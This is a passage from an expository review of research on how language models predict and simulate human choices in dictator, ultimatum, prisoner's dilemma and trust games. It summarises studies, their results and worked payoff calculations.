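*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest recent tests. It gave 20 models the rules of seven economic games, including the dictator game, and had them simulate people's first moves. The human data came from MobLab, an online platform for such games with players in more than 50 countries. Each model's score was the Wasserstein distance between its answers and the human ones, so lower scores are closer to human play. In the main results, which combine all the games, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, scored 27.5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July 2026, scored 24.9 and 26.7. The best general-purpose model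 was the older DeepSeek V3.2, at 16.9. Two random samples of the human players would differ by only about 2.

The newer models' answers also varied less than people's. Across the games and several survey tasks, Claude Opus 5's answers varied about half as much, and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 63% as much. Huang and colleagues also measured how far each model's average was from the human average, but this combined measure doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, so it can't show whether the overestimate of giving has shrunk.

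In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found the same crowding in even newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. They ran eight language models 50 times in each of seven game roles, including the dictator, and compared the answers with human play. The models usually chose amounts that are common among people, but all eight matched the overall spread of human choices less closely than a uniform distribution, in which every amount is equally common. As a share of the range, GPT-6 Sol's answers were about 16 percentage points further from the human answers than the uniform distribution was, and Gemini 4 Argon's were about 15 points further.

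Saxena and colleagues got better results from decision models, a new type of system that assigns a probability to each option instead of writing text. The four leading decision models matched the spread of human answers more closely than the language models did in 79 of 80 comparisons, but they were worse at picking the most common answers. These results also combine all seven roles.

Neither study asked a model for the whole distribution of giving at once, as Capraro and colleagues did with GPT-4, which predicted three peaks. A model that gives nearly the same answer each time it plays one person may still be able to describe how people differ. The clustered answers in these tests are therefore a flaw in simulated play, and newer models could do better when asked to describe the whole distribution.

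In *General Social Agents* (2025), GPT-4o played six simple two-option dictator games 1,000 times each. People were divided in five of the six games, but GPT-4o favoured one option in nearly every game.

Many other studies report only how models play the game themselves, not how much they predict people will give. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models all gave more than people do. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared ten models with people across both games. Four were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and the other four were more generous at some stakes and less generous at others.

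Models' own play shows a preference for equality over generosity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found that a small Llama model gave 46.4% on average, and still gave only 49.1% when the prompt told it to be generous. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), models and people could each transfer up to 30 cents. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave either 15 cents or nothing in every run but one, and never more than 15, while eight people gave all 30. If newer models assumed that people behave as the models do, they would predict too many equal splits and too few people who give everything, the opposite of GPT-4's error in 2023. Testing this would require asking them for the same kind of forecast that GPT-4 made.

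## Predicting which offers people will accept

In the ultimatum game the responder can refuse the offer, so a proposer who wants to earn money has to predict the lowest amount the responder will accept. The proposer gives away money unnecessarily by offering more than that amount and gets nothing by offering less.

### When an equal split pays best

Suppose a proposer with $10 offers *x* dollars, and let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the responder's threshold is *x* or less. The responder accepts with that probability, and the proposer then keeps 10 − *x*. The expected payoff is therefore

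(10 − *x*) × *P*(*x*)

The invented table below applies this formula to two groups of responders, one strict and one lenient.

| Offer | Strict group accepts | Expected payoff | Lenient group accepts | Expected payoff | Acceptance needed to match an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% | $0.90 | 40% | $3.60 | 56% |
| $2 | 25% | $2.00 | 60% | $4.80 | 63% |
| $3 | 50% | $3.50 | 85% | $5.95 | 71% |
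| $4 | 80% | $4.80 | 95% | $5.70 | 83% |
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 100% | $5.00 | |

A proposer who cares only about money should offer the strict group $5 and the lenient group $3. Everyone accepts half, so an equal split guarantees the proposer $5. A smaller offer of $*x* earns more on average only if the probability that responders accept it is above 5/(10 − *x*), the threshold in the last column. For example, offering $4 instead of $5 earns more only if fewer than one in six responders refuse. An equal split earns the proposer the most when the acceptance rate for every smaller offer is below its threshold, as in the strict group.

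A small change in the forecast can change the best offer. If 85% of the strict group accepted $4, that offer would earn the proposer $5.10 on average, which is more than the equal split earns. A proposer who still offered half would lose only ten cents, so a wrong forecast isn't always expensive. When everyone accepts half, offering more than half always earns the proposer less.

### Real acceptance rates

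CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, part of an economics textbook, gives acceptance rates for farmers in Kenya and students in the United States, from experiments that Joseph Henrich and colleagues published in 2006. The expected payoffs in the table below are percentages of the whole sum.

| Offer | Farmers accept | Expected payoff | Students accept | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
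| 10% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 54% |
| 20% | 10% | 8% | 65% | 52% |
| 30% | 52% | 36% | 85% | 60% |
| 40% | 96% | 58% | 90% | 54% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The most profitable offer, 40% among the farmers and 30% among the students, was also the most common offer in each group. Proposers in both groups may have predicted well which offers responders would accept, although the farmers may also have offered 40% because they disliked inequality.

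A bad forecast cost proposers much more among the farmers than among the students. Among the students, any offer from 10% to 50% earned the proposer between 50% and 60% of the money on average. Among the farmers, a proposer who offered 30%, the most profitable offer among the students, earned over a third less than one who offered 40%.

A responder's nationality also isn't enough to predict which offers they will accept. Rural Missourians rejected low offers even more often than the Kenyan farmers did, and almost every Missouri proposer offered half. In Papua New Guinea, responders commonly refused offers of more than half, perhaps because they disliked inequality in their own favour or did not want to owe someone for a large gift.

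Acceptance also depends on the stakes and the procedure. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders reject offers less often when the sum being divided is larger, and more often when they have to decide before they see the offer.

### Simulated responders

Researchers can also have a model play the responder, as Aher and colleagues did, and compare its predicted acceptance rates with these real ones. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), researchers told a model to impersonate a human called Jerry, described an offer from John, and asked it to complete the sentence "Jerry decides to". Of the eleven offers they tried, the model always refused the two lowest, accepted the third-lowest in 20% of runs and the fourth-lowest in 90%, and always accepted the rest.

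The number of offers suggests that they rose in steps of 10% of the money. If so, nearly all the simulated Jerrys had a threshold of 20% or 30%. Real responders differ much more from one another. Among the American students, 60% accepted an offer of 10%, while 10% refused an offer of 40%. A proposer relying on the simulation would offer 30%, which happens to be the best offer for those students but a poor one for the Kenyan farmers.

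### Offers from 7% to 68%

Araujo and Uhlig studied the proposer's decision by giving six models sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 to divide. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. This made 16 conditions, and they ran each one at least 50 times, starting a new conversation every time. They discarded incomplete answers and answers whose two shares did not add up to the total.

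They also asked the models, acting as responders or as advisers to responders, for the smallest share worth accepting. The table gives averages over all conditions.

| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

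Human proposers offer about 40% of the total. Two of the six models offered more than 60% on average. This is hard to explain as a prediction of what people will accept, since nearly everyone accepts half. All six models offered more than the minimum they would have accepted themselves.

These averages combine very different conditions. Four models offered more to a person than to another AI, by about 27 percentage points for DeepSeek, 13 for the smaller Llama, and 7 each for GPT-5 mini and Mistral. They may have expected people to be harder to please. Gemma offered people 24 points less than it offered AIs, and the larger Llama offered both about the same.

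A good forecaster should expect people to accept smaller shares of larger sums, because refusing a tenth of $10 costs a responder $1, while refusing a tenth of $10,000 costs $1,000. DeepSeek, Mistral and both Llama models lowered the share they offered by between 5 and 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the sum, a much steeper fall than among human proposers. GPT-5 mini offered nearly the same share whatever the sum, and Gemma offered larger shares as the sum grew.

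### How much money the offers lose

Araujo and Uhlig then estimated how much of the attainable money each proposer gave up. They assumed that every person accepts 25% or more and refuses anything less. If the sum is 100, a proposer who knows this can offer 25 and keep 75. The forgone payoff is the shortfall from 75, as a share of 75:

(75 − amount earned) / 75

A proposer who offers 7% earns nothing because the responder rejects the offer. An equal split earns the proposer 50, a third less than the maximum possible. Offering 90% earns 10, or 87% less than the maximum, and even an average human offer of 40% earns a fifth less. The table of results for human responders has gaps because the published estimates don't cover every combination.

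| Model | Forgone when playing for itself | Forgone when advising a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 60% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | |

Some models lost similar amounts by offering people too little or too much. GPT-5 mini and Gemma mostly offered less than 25%, and the assumed responder refused. The smaller Llama, when playing for itself, offered more than 80% on average and kept very little.

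The larger Llama made both errors, offering too much in some cases and too little in others. When it played for itself against a person, its average offer was about 73%, according to the published regression estimates. If the responder had accepted every offer, the model would have given up about 63%. It actually gave up 97%, so some of its offers must have been too low for the responder to accept, and others must have given away nearly everything. When it advised a person, its average offer fell to about 18%, and most of the loss came from rejection.

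DeepSeek lost the least. When it advised a person facing another person, it recommended a little under half.

How serious some of these errors look depends on the assumed threshold of 25%. The next table shows the forgone payoff recalculated with the acceptance rates from Kenya and the United States, comparing each offer with the most profitable one in that group. The last row assumes that everyone accepts an offer of 90%, which the experiments did not test.

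| Offer | Fixed 25% threshold | American students | Kenyan farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| 50% | 33% | 16% | 13% |
| 90% | 87% | 83% | 83% |

Proposers who give away nearly everything lose a lot of money in all three columns. A low offer also loses a lot among the farmers, but very little among the students, 60% of whom accept a tenth of the money. An equal split loses at most about half as much as the fixed threshold suggests, because real proposers who offer less than half risk some refusals. The figures for Llama 3.2 are therefore more reliable than those for GPT-5 mini and Gemma. However, GPT-5 mini advised people playing against other people to offer only about 4% on average, and the student data include no positive offers that small.

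Against AI responders, Araujo and Uhlig used each model's own average threshold in the matching condition instead of 25%. This can exaggerate tiny differences. When GPT-5 mini advised a person facing an AI, its recommended offers and its own thresholds were both around 1% of the money, but the offers were a fraction of a percentage point too low. Because the measure counts such offers as a total loss, its advice lost 96% of the attainable payoff.

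Five of the six models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the extreme offers may not be typical of the chatbots most people use. *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini. All five offered between 30% and 47%, close to what people offer, but they still gave up between 25% and 63% of the attainable payoff.

All five also offered more when the responder was a person, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Gu concludes that preference training leads models to behave as if they were human. A simpler explanation for the higher offers is that the models expect people to reject offers more often than AIs do. But that doesn't explain why the chatbots also demanded more when acting for a person than when acting for themselves.

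### Fear of rejection and other motives

Araujo and Uhlig prompted the models to explain each offer, and the explanations for generous offers were mostly about the risk of rejection. Many described a larger offer as a kind of insurance and mentioned fairness mainly as a way to get the offer accepted. Some justified a generous offer as the safe choice because the responder's needs or threshold were unknown.

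This fear need not come from a forecast. Mistral advised a person facing an AI to keep $1 of $10 and offer $9, with the stated aim of maximising the chance of getting anything at all. That offer can earn at most $1, so an equal split would earn more on average if the AI had more than a 20% chance of accepting it, and any ordinary forecast would be higher than that. But a larger offer looks at least as safe as a smaller one, whatever the acceptance rates are. A model that aims only to avoid ending up with nothing could therefore predict exactly how people respond to each offer and still give nearly everything away.

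GPT-5 mini's low offers came with a clearer prediction of how the responder would act. In one explanation, it wrote that a rational responder should accept anything above zero, so an offer of 1% would earn the most. Here the error is in the prediction, which assumes that the responder would only try to maximize its own payoff.

In a later summary of the study, Araujo and Uhlig say that the very generous offers reflect the risk of rejection. They were more cautious in the January 2026 version, where they warned that a model's stated reason doesn't reliably show what produced its offer. Their results support the warning. Several explanations appealed to "tit-for-tat", a strategy for repeated games that makes no sense in a single round. Many models also moved away from equal splits when the stakes or the opponent changed, while still explaining their offers in terms of fairness.

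The January version also suggests that preference training makes some models too accommodating. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare the same model before and after that training.

Generosity can also raise offers without any fear of rejection. Zhang and colleagues showed this by changing the internal activity of their small Llama model. They had it play the dictator game under instructions to be generous and under instructions to be selfish, and recorded how its internal activity differed. They then had it play the ultimatum game without either instruction. Adding the difference to the model's activity raised its offers, and subtracting it lowered them. Since the recipient in the dictator game can't reject anything, the difference probably had little to do with rejection.

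The same change also raised the smallest offer the model would accept as a responder. A purely generous responder would accept smaller offers, so the researchers may have strengthened a concern for fairness rather than generosity. They didn't ask the model which offers it expected others to accept. Those predictions may have changed along with its preferences, especially if the model bases them on what it would accept itself.

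Researchers could separate these motives by asking a model how likely a responder is to accept each possible offer, calculating the most profitable offer from those probabilities, and comparing it with the offer the model makes. If the two matched but the offer lost money, the error would be in the forecast. If the model offered far more than its forecast justified, the cause would be generosity or excessive caution about rejection. Araujo and Uhlig asked only for offers, thresholds and reasons, so their experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

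### Offers with and without the threat of rejection

Comparing a model's ultimatum game offers with its dictator game gifts is a rougher way to test whether it considers that an offer might be rejected. People give about 28% of the money in the dictator game and offer about 40% in the ultimatum game, and economists usually attribute much of the difference to the threat of rejection. A model that considers this threat should also offer more when the other player can refuse.

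An early version of GPT-3.5 failed this test by recommending that people give less when the other player could reject the offer. Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, asked it how much of 10 euros a person should give. On average it recommended 6.44 euros in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, and 4.13 in the ultimatum game, where they can. The 4.13 figure is close to what people offer, but the drop from 6.44 makes it doubtful that the model was forecasting what responders want.

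Polachek and colleagues ran the comparison on ten models. They adapted the instructions of a 2011 experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues in villages in north-east India. That experiment used sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest equal to about 1,600 hours of local wages, and Polachek and colleagues added a sum of 200,000. They told each model to respond as if it were human and queried it 150 times in each condition. The table gives the average ultimatum offers for sums up to 20,000 rupees.

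| Proposer | Average ultimatum offer | More than in the dictator game? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the largest sum |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| People in the 2011 experiment | 19% | Not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
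| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

Five of the ten models offered more when the responder could refuse than when it could not. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five fail to distinguish between the two games. Newer models from OpenAI and Google did better than most of their predecessors, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not raise its offer, while the slightly older Claude Opus 4.1 did.

The wording of the instructions weakens this conclusion. Andersen and colleagues wanted low offers so that they could observe many rejections. They explained in the instructions that a responder who wants to earn as much as possible should accept any positive offer, and that the proposer would then do best to offer the minimum. This explains why human offers averaged only 19%, less than half the usual figure. It also gives the proposer a prediction of how the responder will behave. The dictator version recommends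 giving the minimum too, but the recipient makes no decision that the model could predict. A model that offered less in the ultimatum game may have believed what the instructions implied about the responder, rather than overlooked the possibility of rejection.

A model can also pass the test without accurately predicting which offers people will accept. DeepSeek-R1 passed because it gave almost nothing in the dictator game and slightly more in the ultimatum game, where its most common offer was one rupee. GPT-5.1 also passed, but its offers were more than twice as large as those of people given the same instructions. If responders accepted those people's offers, GPT-5.1 offered more than it needed to.

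DeepSeek-R1 was the only model whose reasoning the researchers could read. In one example, with 20 rupees to divide, it first wrote that a rational responder should accept 1 rupee. It then drew on published studies showing that people often refuse low offers as unfair and that proposers tend to offer 30% to 40%. It compared offers of 4 and 5 rupees, looking for the smallest one that a responder would probably accept. Although the model could apply findings about human behavior to the choice, its most common offer was still the one that suits a purely selfish responder.

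To see whether a reminder would help, Polachek and colleagues ended the prompt by repeating the instruction to respond as a human. Seven of the ten models then offered more. Many of them already offered more than the people in the original experiment, so the reminder often moved them further from the human result.

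## Predicting whether trust and cooperation will be returned

A proposer in the ultimatum game has to predict how people react to a low offer. The first mover in a sequential prisoner's dilemma has to predict how often people cooperate with someone who has just cooperated and with someone who has just defected. The player needs both predictions to compare the expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting.

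### After cooperation and after defection

Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for both predictions. Their game had the following payoffs in points, with the first mover's listed first.

| | Second mover cooperates | Second mover defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First mover cooperates** | 30, 30 | 5, 50 |
| **First mover defects** | 50, 5 | 10, 10 |

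The prompt described a single game against another human, called the moves A and B, and left five blanks. The model first filled in its move as first mover, its response to defection and its response to cooperation. It then estimated how often the other person would cooperate after each of its own possible first moves. Bauer and colleagues ran the prompt 200 times with each model in the summer of 2023. They compared the answers with those of 96 people who had played the same game, and answered the same questions about how often others would cooperate, in the experiment by Miettinen and colleagues.

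| | Cooperation after cooperation | Cooperation after defection |
|---|---|---|
| What people did | 47% | 16% |
| What people expected | 48.6% | 19.6% |
| What GPT-4 expected | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| What GPT-3.5 expected | 59.2% | 68.7% |

People predicted each other's choices with average errors of less than four percentage points. GPT-4 overestimated how often people would cooperate, by 18 points after the other player cooperated and by 43 points after the other player defected. GPT-3.5 predicted that people would cooperate more often with a defector than with a cooperator.

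To see what these errors would cost, let *p* be the probability that the second mover cooperates after cooperation, and *q* the probability that they cooperate after defection. A first mover who cares only about their own points should cooperate if

30*p* + 5(1 − *p*) ≥ 50*q* + 10(1 − *q*)

The left side is what cooperating earns on average, and the right side is what defecting earns. Multiplying out gives 5 + 25*p* ≥ 10 + 40*q*, which simplifies to

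*p* ≥ 1/5 + (8/5)*q*

If nobody ever cooperated with a defector, a 20% chance of reciprocation (*p*) would be enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Each percentage point of *q*, the chance that the second mover cooperates after a defection, raises the required *p* by 1.6 points, because defecting against someone who cooperates anyway is so profitable. Once *q* passes 50%, the required *p* is above 100%, so a selfish first mover should never cooperate.

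Bauer and colleagues used this condition to count the individual runs that fitted pure self-interest. The next table applies the same condition to the averages, a calculation they did not report.

| Rates used | Reciprocation needed | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | 45.6% | 16.75 | 16.4 |
| What people expected | 51.4% | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| What GPT-4 expected | 114% | 21.3 | 33.5 |
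| What GPT-3.5 expected | 130% | 19.8 | 37.5 |

Cooperating and defecting earn a first mover almost the same against the real second movers. Cooperating earns a third of a point more, and different answers from two of the 96 people would reverse the order. GPT-4's forecasts imply that defecting earns over 50% more than cooperating, so a selfish player who believed them would defect, expecting 33.5 points but getting 16.4.

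Only GPT-4's overestimate of cooperation after defection causes this. If GPT-4 had kept its forecast of 65.3% after cooperation but correctly predicted 16% after defection, a selfish player using its forecasts would have expected 21.3 points from cooperating and 16.4 from defecting. If it had instead been right about cooperation and wrong about defection, the player would have expected 16.75 points from cooperating and 33.5 from defecting. Overestimating how often people return cooperation makes a selfish player too willing to cooperate, while overestimating how often they cooperate after defection makes that player too willing to defect. GPT-4 was too optimistic about people, but its more damaging mistake was predicting that they would be kind whatever it did, when human cooperation depends heavily on what the other player has done.

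The prompt may have contributed to this mistake. It was not explicit that the second mover would see the first mover's choice, and a model that did not keep track of the order of moves would naturally give two similar forecasts. GPT-4 also made its forecasts right after its own moves. As second mover, it had cooperated in 93% of runs after the first mover cooperated and in 68.5% after the first mover defected, so it may have based its forecasts of people's play on its own.

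In *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?*, Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld (2025) repeated the study with GPT-4 Turbo, which again cooperated more than people did and overestimated how much people would cooperate.

### What GPT-4's own cooperation reveals

GPT-4 cooperated as first mover in 88% of runs, compared with about 57% of people, even though defection would have been far more profitable according to its own forecasts. Pure self-interest could explain its choices in only 2.5% of runs, compared with the choices of 26% of human participants.

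In an early and widely cited comparison, *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had chatbots play a series of classic games and concluded that they act as if they were maximising the average of their own and their partner's payoffs. GPT-4 may have been doing the same in Bauer and colleagues' game, where a player with that aim should always cooperate. If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives the pair an average of 30 points and defecting gives 27.5. If the other player defects, cooperating gives 27.5 and defecting gives 10. Because such a player would cooperate whatever it expected the other to do, we can't infer its expectations from its move.

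Bauer and colleagues fitted a more flexible account of preferences, which Charness and Rabin proposed in 2002. A player gives the other's payoff a weight *ρ* when ahead or level and a smaller or equal weight *σ* when behind:

*u* = (1 − *ρ*) × own payoff + *ρ* × other's payoff, if ahead or level

*u* = (1 − *σ*) × own payoff + *σ* × other's payoff, if behind

If the first mover cooperated, the second mover can cooperate, which gives both players 30 points, or defect, which gives the second mover 50 and the first mover 5. Defecting is then worth 50 − 45*ρ* to the second mover, who should cooperate if *ρ* is at least 4/9. If the first mover defected, the second mover can defect, which gives both players 10 points, or cooperate, which gives the second mover 5 and the first mover 50. The second mover should then cooperate if *σ* is at least 1/9.

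With suitable weights, this model fits the moves and forecasts in 97% of GPT-4's runs, 84.5% of GPT-3.5's, and 79.2% of the human cases. Bauer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 pursues its goals more rationally than people do. But the model also fits 72.5% of answers that the researchers generated at random, because they could choose the weights separately for each pattern of moves. In 169 of GPT-4's 200 runs, the best-fitting *ρ* was 1, which describes a player who cares only about the other player's points when ahead. Such a player would cooperate first under almost any forecast, so the good fit is weak evidence that GPT-4 used its forecasts.

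There is some evidence that GPT-4's expectations of reciprocation affected its own cooperation, at least a little. Across runs, its cooperation rate rose by 9 percentage points for every 10-point rise in expected reciprocation, compared with 5 points among people. Bauer and colleagues found no reliable relationship for GPT-3.5.

### How much trust models expect people to repay

An investor's transfer in the trust game also reflects both generosity and the return the investor expects. Experimenters can separate the two by running the game without letting the trustee send anything back, which makes it a dictator game with a tripled gift.

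Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, compared how much models sent when the trustee could return money and when the trustee couldn't. The models, now several generations old, played as 53 invented people. In an earlier experiment, human participants sent an average of $6.00 of their $10 when a return was possible and $3.60 when it wasn't. GPT-4 sent $6.90 and $6.30. Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do. Both sent more when a return was possible, but the difference was $2.40 for people and only 60 cents for GPT-4, so most of GPT-4's apparent trust was money it would have given away anyway. Smaller models, such as the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, didn't send more when a return was possible.

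A second test in the same study shows that even the remaining part isn't purely a forecast. Participants chose between a fixed sum and a gamble with a 46% chance of success. The outcome depended on chance in one version and on a trustee's trustworthiness in the other. Among people, 29% took the gamble when it depended on chance and 54% when it depended on a trustee. For GPT-4, the figures were 21% and 72%. The instructions set the same odds in both versions, so a more optimistic forecast can't explain the preference for relying on a person.

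Researchers can measure a model's expectations more directly by asking for them. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) did this with 20 models in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*. They showed each model five invented investments and the amount returned from each, then asked what fraction of 100 tokens a new trustee would return. They used the answer to generate five new examples, showed the model only those, and asked again, repeating the process for 30 rounds.

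Suppose the first examples show trustees returning 80%. A model with a lower prior expectation might predict 65%. The next examples would then average about 65%, and the model might predict 55%. Five examples are weak evidence, so each prediction falls between the examples' average and the model's prior expectation. After enough rounds, the starting rate no longer matters and the predictions settle around that expectation. Yan and colleagues started chains of these rounds at nine rates, from 10% to 90%, and found that they usually settled within 20 rounds.

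Yan and colleagues compared the models' predictions with human behaviour in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, where trustees returned 37% on average. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest. The newer GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted that trustees would return less than people do. The predictions of Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B had two separate peaks, as if there were two kinds of trustee. These results count against a general rule that language models overestimate how much people return. A small underestimate can matter because the break-even return is a third. A model that predicts a 30% return will predict a loss from trusting the average trustee, when the actual average of 37% would give a small profit.

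The match with people is less certain for the spread of the forecasts than for their average. Yan and colleagues use a standard deviation of 11 percentage points for people, but this probably describes how much the averages of whole experiments differ, and individual trustees differ from one another much more. Their prompt also asked for a single number with no explanation, so models that normally reason at length may forecast differently if allowed to do so.

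Predictions from simulated trustees are less consistent. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) reports trust games played by the public chat versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points. The sender could transfer 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, and the receiver got three times that amount. In the one-shot game, the models sent about half of their points, as people did. As receivers, they returned between 23% and 32% of all the points they held, while people returned 17%.

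That gap would mislead anyone who used the models to decide how much to send. A receiver who is sent 12 points holds 48. At the human rate, the receiver returns about 8 and the sender loses 4. At the models' rates, the receiver returns between 11 and 15, so sending everything looks roughly safe or even profitable. This calculation assumes that receivers return the same share whatever they get. When the same partners played six rounds, the models no longer all erred in the same direction. In the first round, people returned 34%, ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, and Claude and Bard returned between 17% and 21%.

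The models also failed to reproduce how people react to each other over several rounds. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, human senders raised their next transfer by about 14 points. ChatGPT-4 and Bard hardly reacted, and Claude sent slightly less. Ou and colleagues found some reactions in particular versions of the game, but these mostly disappeared or changed direction when the number of rounds was uncertain. Telling ChatGPT-4 to be selfish or unselfish made its reactions somewhat more stable.

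The design limits what we can conclude about prediction from these results. Each model played both roles and wrote out several games at once in a single conversation, so it never had to guess what an independent partner would do. The human comparison group was 82 women in an experiment on testosterone. The study is better evidence that these chatbots simulated human partners poorly than that they misjudged people when asked.

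### Which people models trust

Outside the laboratory, people usually know something about the person they are deciding whether to trust, as a lender does about an applicant or a parent about a babysitter. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, studied how models use such information. They described people as high or low in competence, benevolence (wanting to do good to others) and integrity, and varied their age, gender and religion. They then asked the models to decide how to rate a manager, how much to lend a business owner, how much to donate to someone founding a charity, how many days to travel with a guide, or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. They ran 43,200 simulations with five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5, and put the same situations to 1,000 people.

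Models and people mostly agreed on the direction of the effects, and both trusted competent and honest people more, but the models reacted much more strongly to the descriptions. On average, they scored a highly competent manager 3.58 points above an incompetent one, compared with a difference of 1.57 points for people. For loans, the correlation between competence and trust was 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.18 for people. Part of the gap in correlations arises because repeated runs of one model vary less than 200 different people do. This doesn't affect the difference in points, which fits Mannekote and colleagues' finding that models' forecasts exaggerate how much traits affect trust.

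The models also rated the three traits more independently than people did, which is closer to the textbook theory of trust. People who judged someone competent tended to see them as kind and honest too, which psychologists call a halo effect. The models gave more weight to kindness in most situations, while people relied more on competence and integrity. In the donation decisions, none of the three traits had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

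Demographic details influenced the models most when money was involved. In the loan scenario, most models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to an otherwise identical woman, and applicants described as Jewish received between about $2,000 and $14,000 more, depending on the model. Human participants showed weaker and less consistent effects, but they gave far fewer answers, which made small biases harder to detect. The people described are fictional, so nobody can check whether they would have repaid a loan. Lerman and Dover instead measured whether models agree with human judgments of trustworthiness, which may also be wrong.

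Yan and colleagues reversed the situation and asked GPT-4.1 how much a trustee would return to different kinds of investor. They described the investor as warm or cold and as competent or incompetent, and fitted the expected share as

*r* = 0.184 + 0.161*W* + 0.017*C* + 0.086*WC*

where *W* is 1 for a warm investor, *C* is 1 for a competent one, and both are otherwise 0. GPT-4.1 expected trustees to return 18% to an investor with neither quality, 20% to one who was only competent, 35% to one who was only warm, and 45% to one who was both. If these forecasts were right, a cold investor would lose at least two-fifths of any money they sent, however able they were, and a warm one would at least break even. Psychologists do find that people attach more importance to warmth than to competence, but Yan and colleagues had no human trust games with these investors to compare with the forecasts.

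Most of the models that Xie and colleagues tested sent more money to a human trustee than to another language model. Vicuna 33B raised its average transfer by 40 cents when told that the trustee was human and cut it by 84 cents when told that the trustee was a language model. As with the ultimatum offers that Araujo and Uhlig recorded, a larger transfer could mean either that the model expects a higher return or that it has more goodwill towards people.

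*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, October 2026) recorded both forecasts and transfers, and found that the two can diverge. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on thousands of invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI assistants. The documents described the same tasks but gave users different motives. In one set most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them. The researchers then had each copy play the investor with $10, and asked it in a separate conversation how much it would expect back if it sent everything.

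When given no information about the trustee's past, the copy trained on documents about exploitative users predicted smaller repayments than the copy trained on documents about helpful users. The gap was largest when the trustee was an AI user, but it also appeared for people in general and for AI agents, which the documents didn't describe.

The amounts that the copies sent didn't always follow these forecasts. When the trustee was an AI user with a record of ten generous exchanges, both copies expected about $15 back from a transfer of $10, so sending everything would have been the profitable choice. The copy trained on helpful users sent $8.60, and the copy trained on exploitative users sent only $3.70. When the record showed ten exchanges in which the trustee had returned little, the copy trained on exploitative users sent 8 cents to a person but $7.19 to a random device. It should have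 treated them alike if it was considering only the expected return.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo 3.1, an open model from another developer. The copy trained on helpful users again sent more to an unfamiliar person, $3.40 against the other copy's $1.10. But it expected slightly less back from a full transfer, $12.60 against $13.20, so ranking the copies' forecasts by their transfers would give the wrong order. Both forecasts were somewhat above the human average of 37%, which is about $11 of the $30 a trustee receives from a full transfer.

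### When both players choose at once

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that cooperation in the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma depends more on players' beliefs about each other's altruism, and on how well those beliefs withstand doubt, than on altruism itself. Most studies of language models don't examine these beliefs. They have a model play many times and check whether it cooperates as often as people do.

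*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest comparison of this kind. It used data from over 500 visitors to a 2014 games festival in Barcelona, who played single rounds with strangers for lottery tickets. In every game, players earned 10 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. The payoff to a lone cooperator ranged from 0 to 10 and the payoff to a lone defector from 5 to 15, which gave 121 different games.

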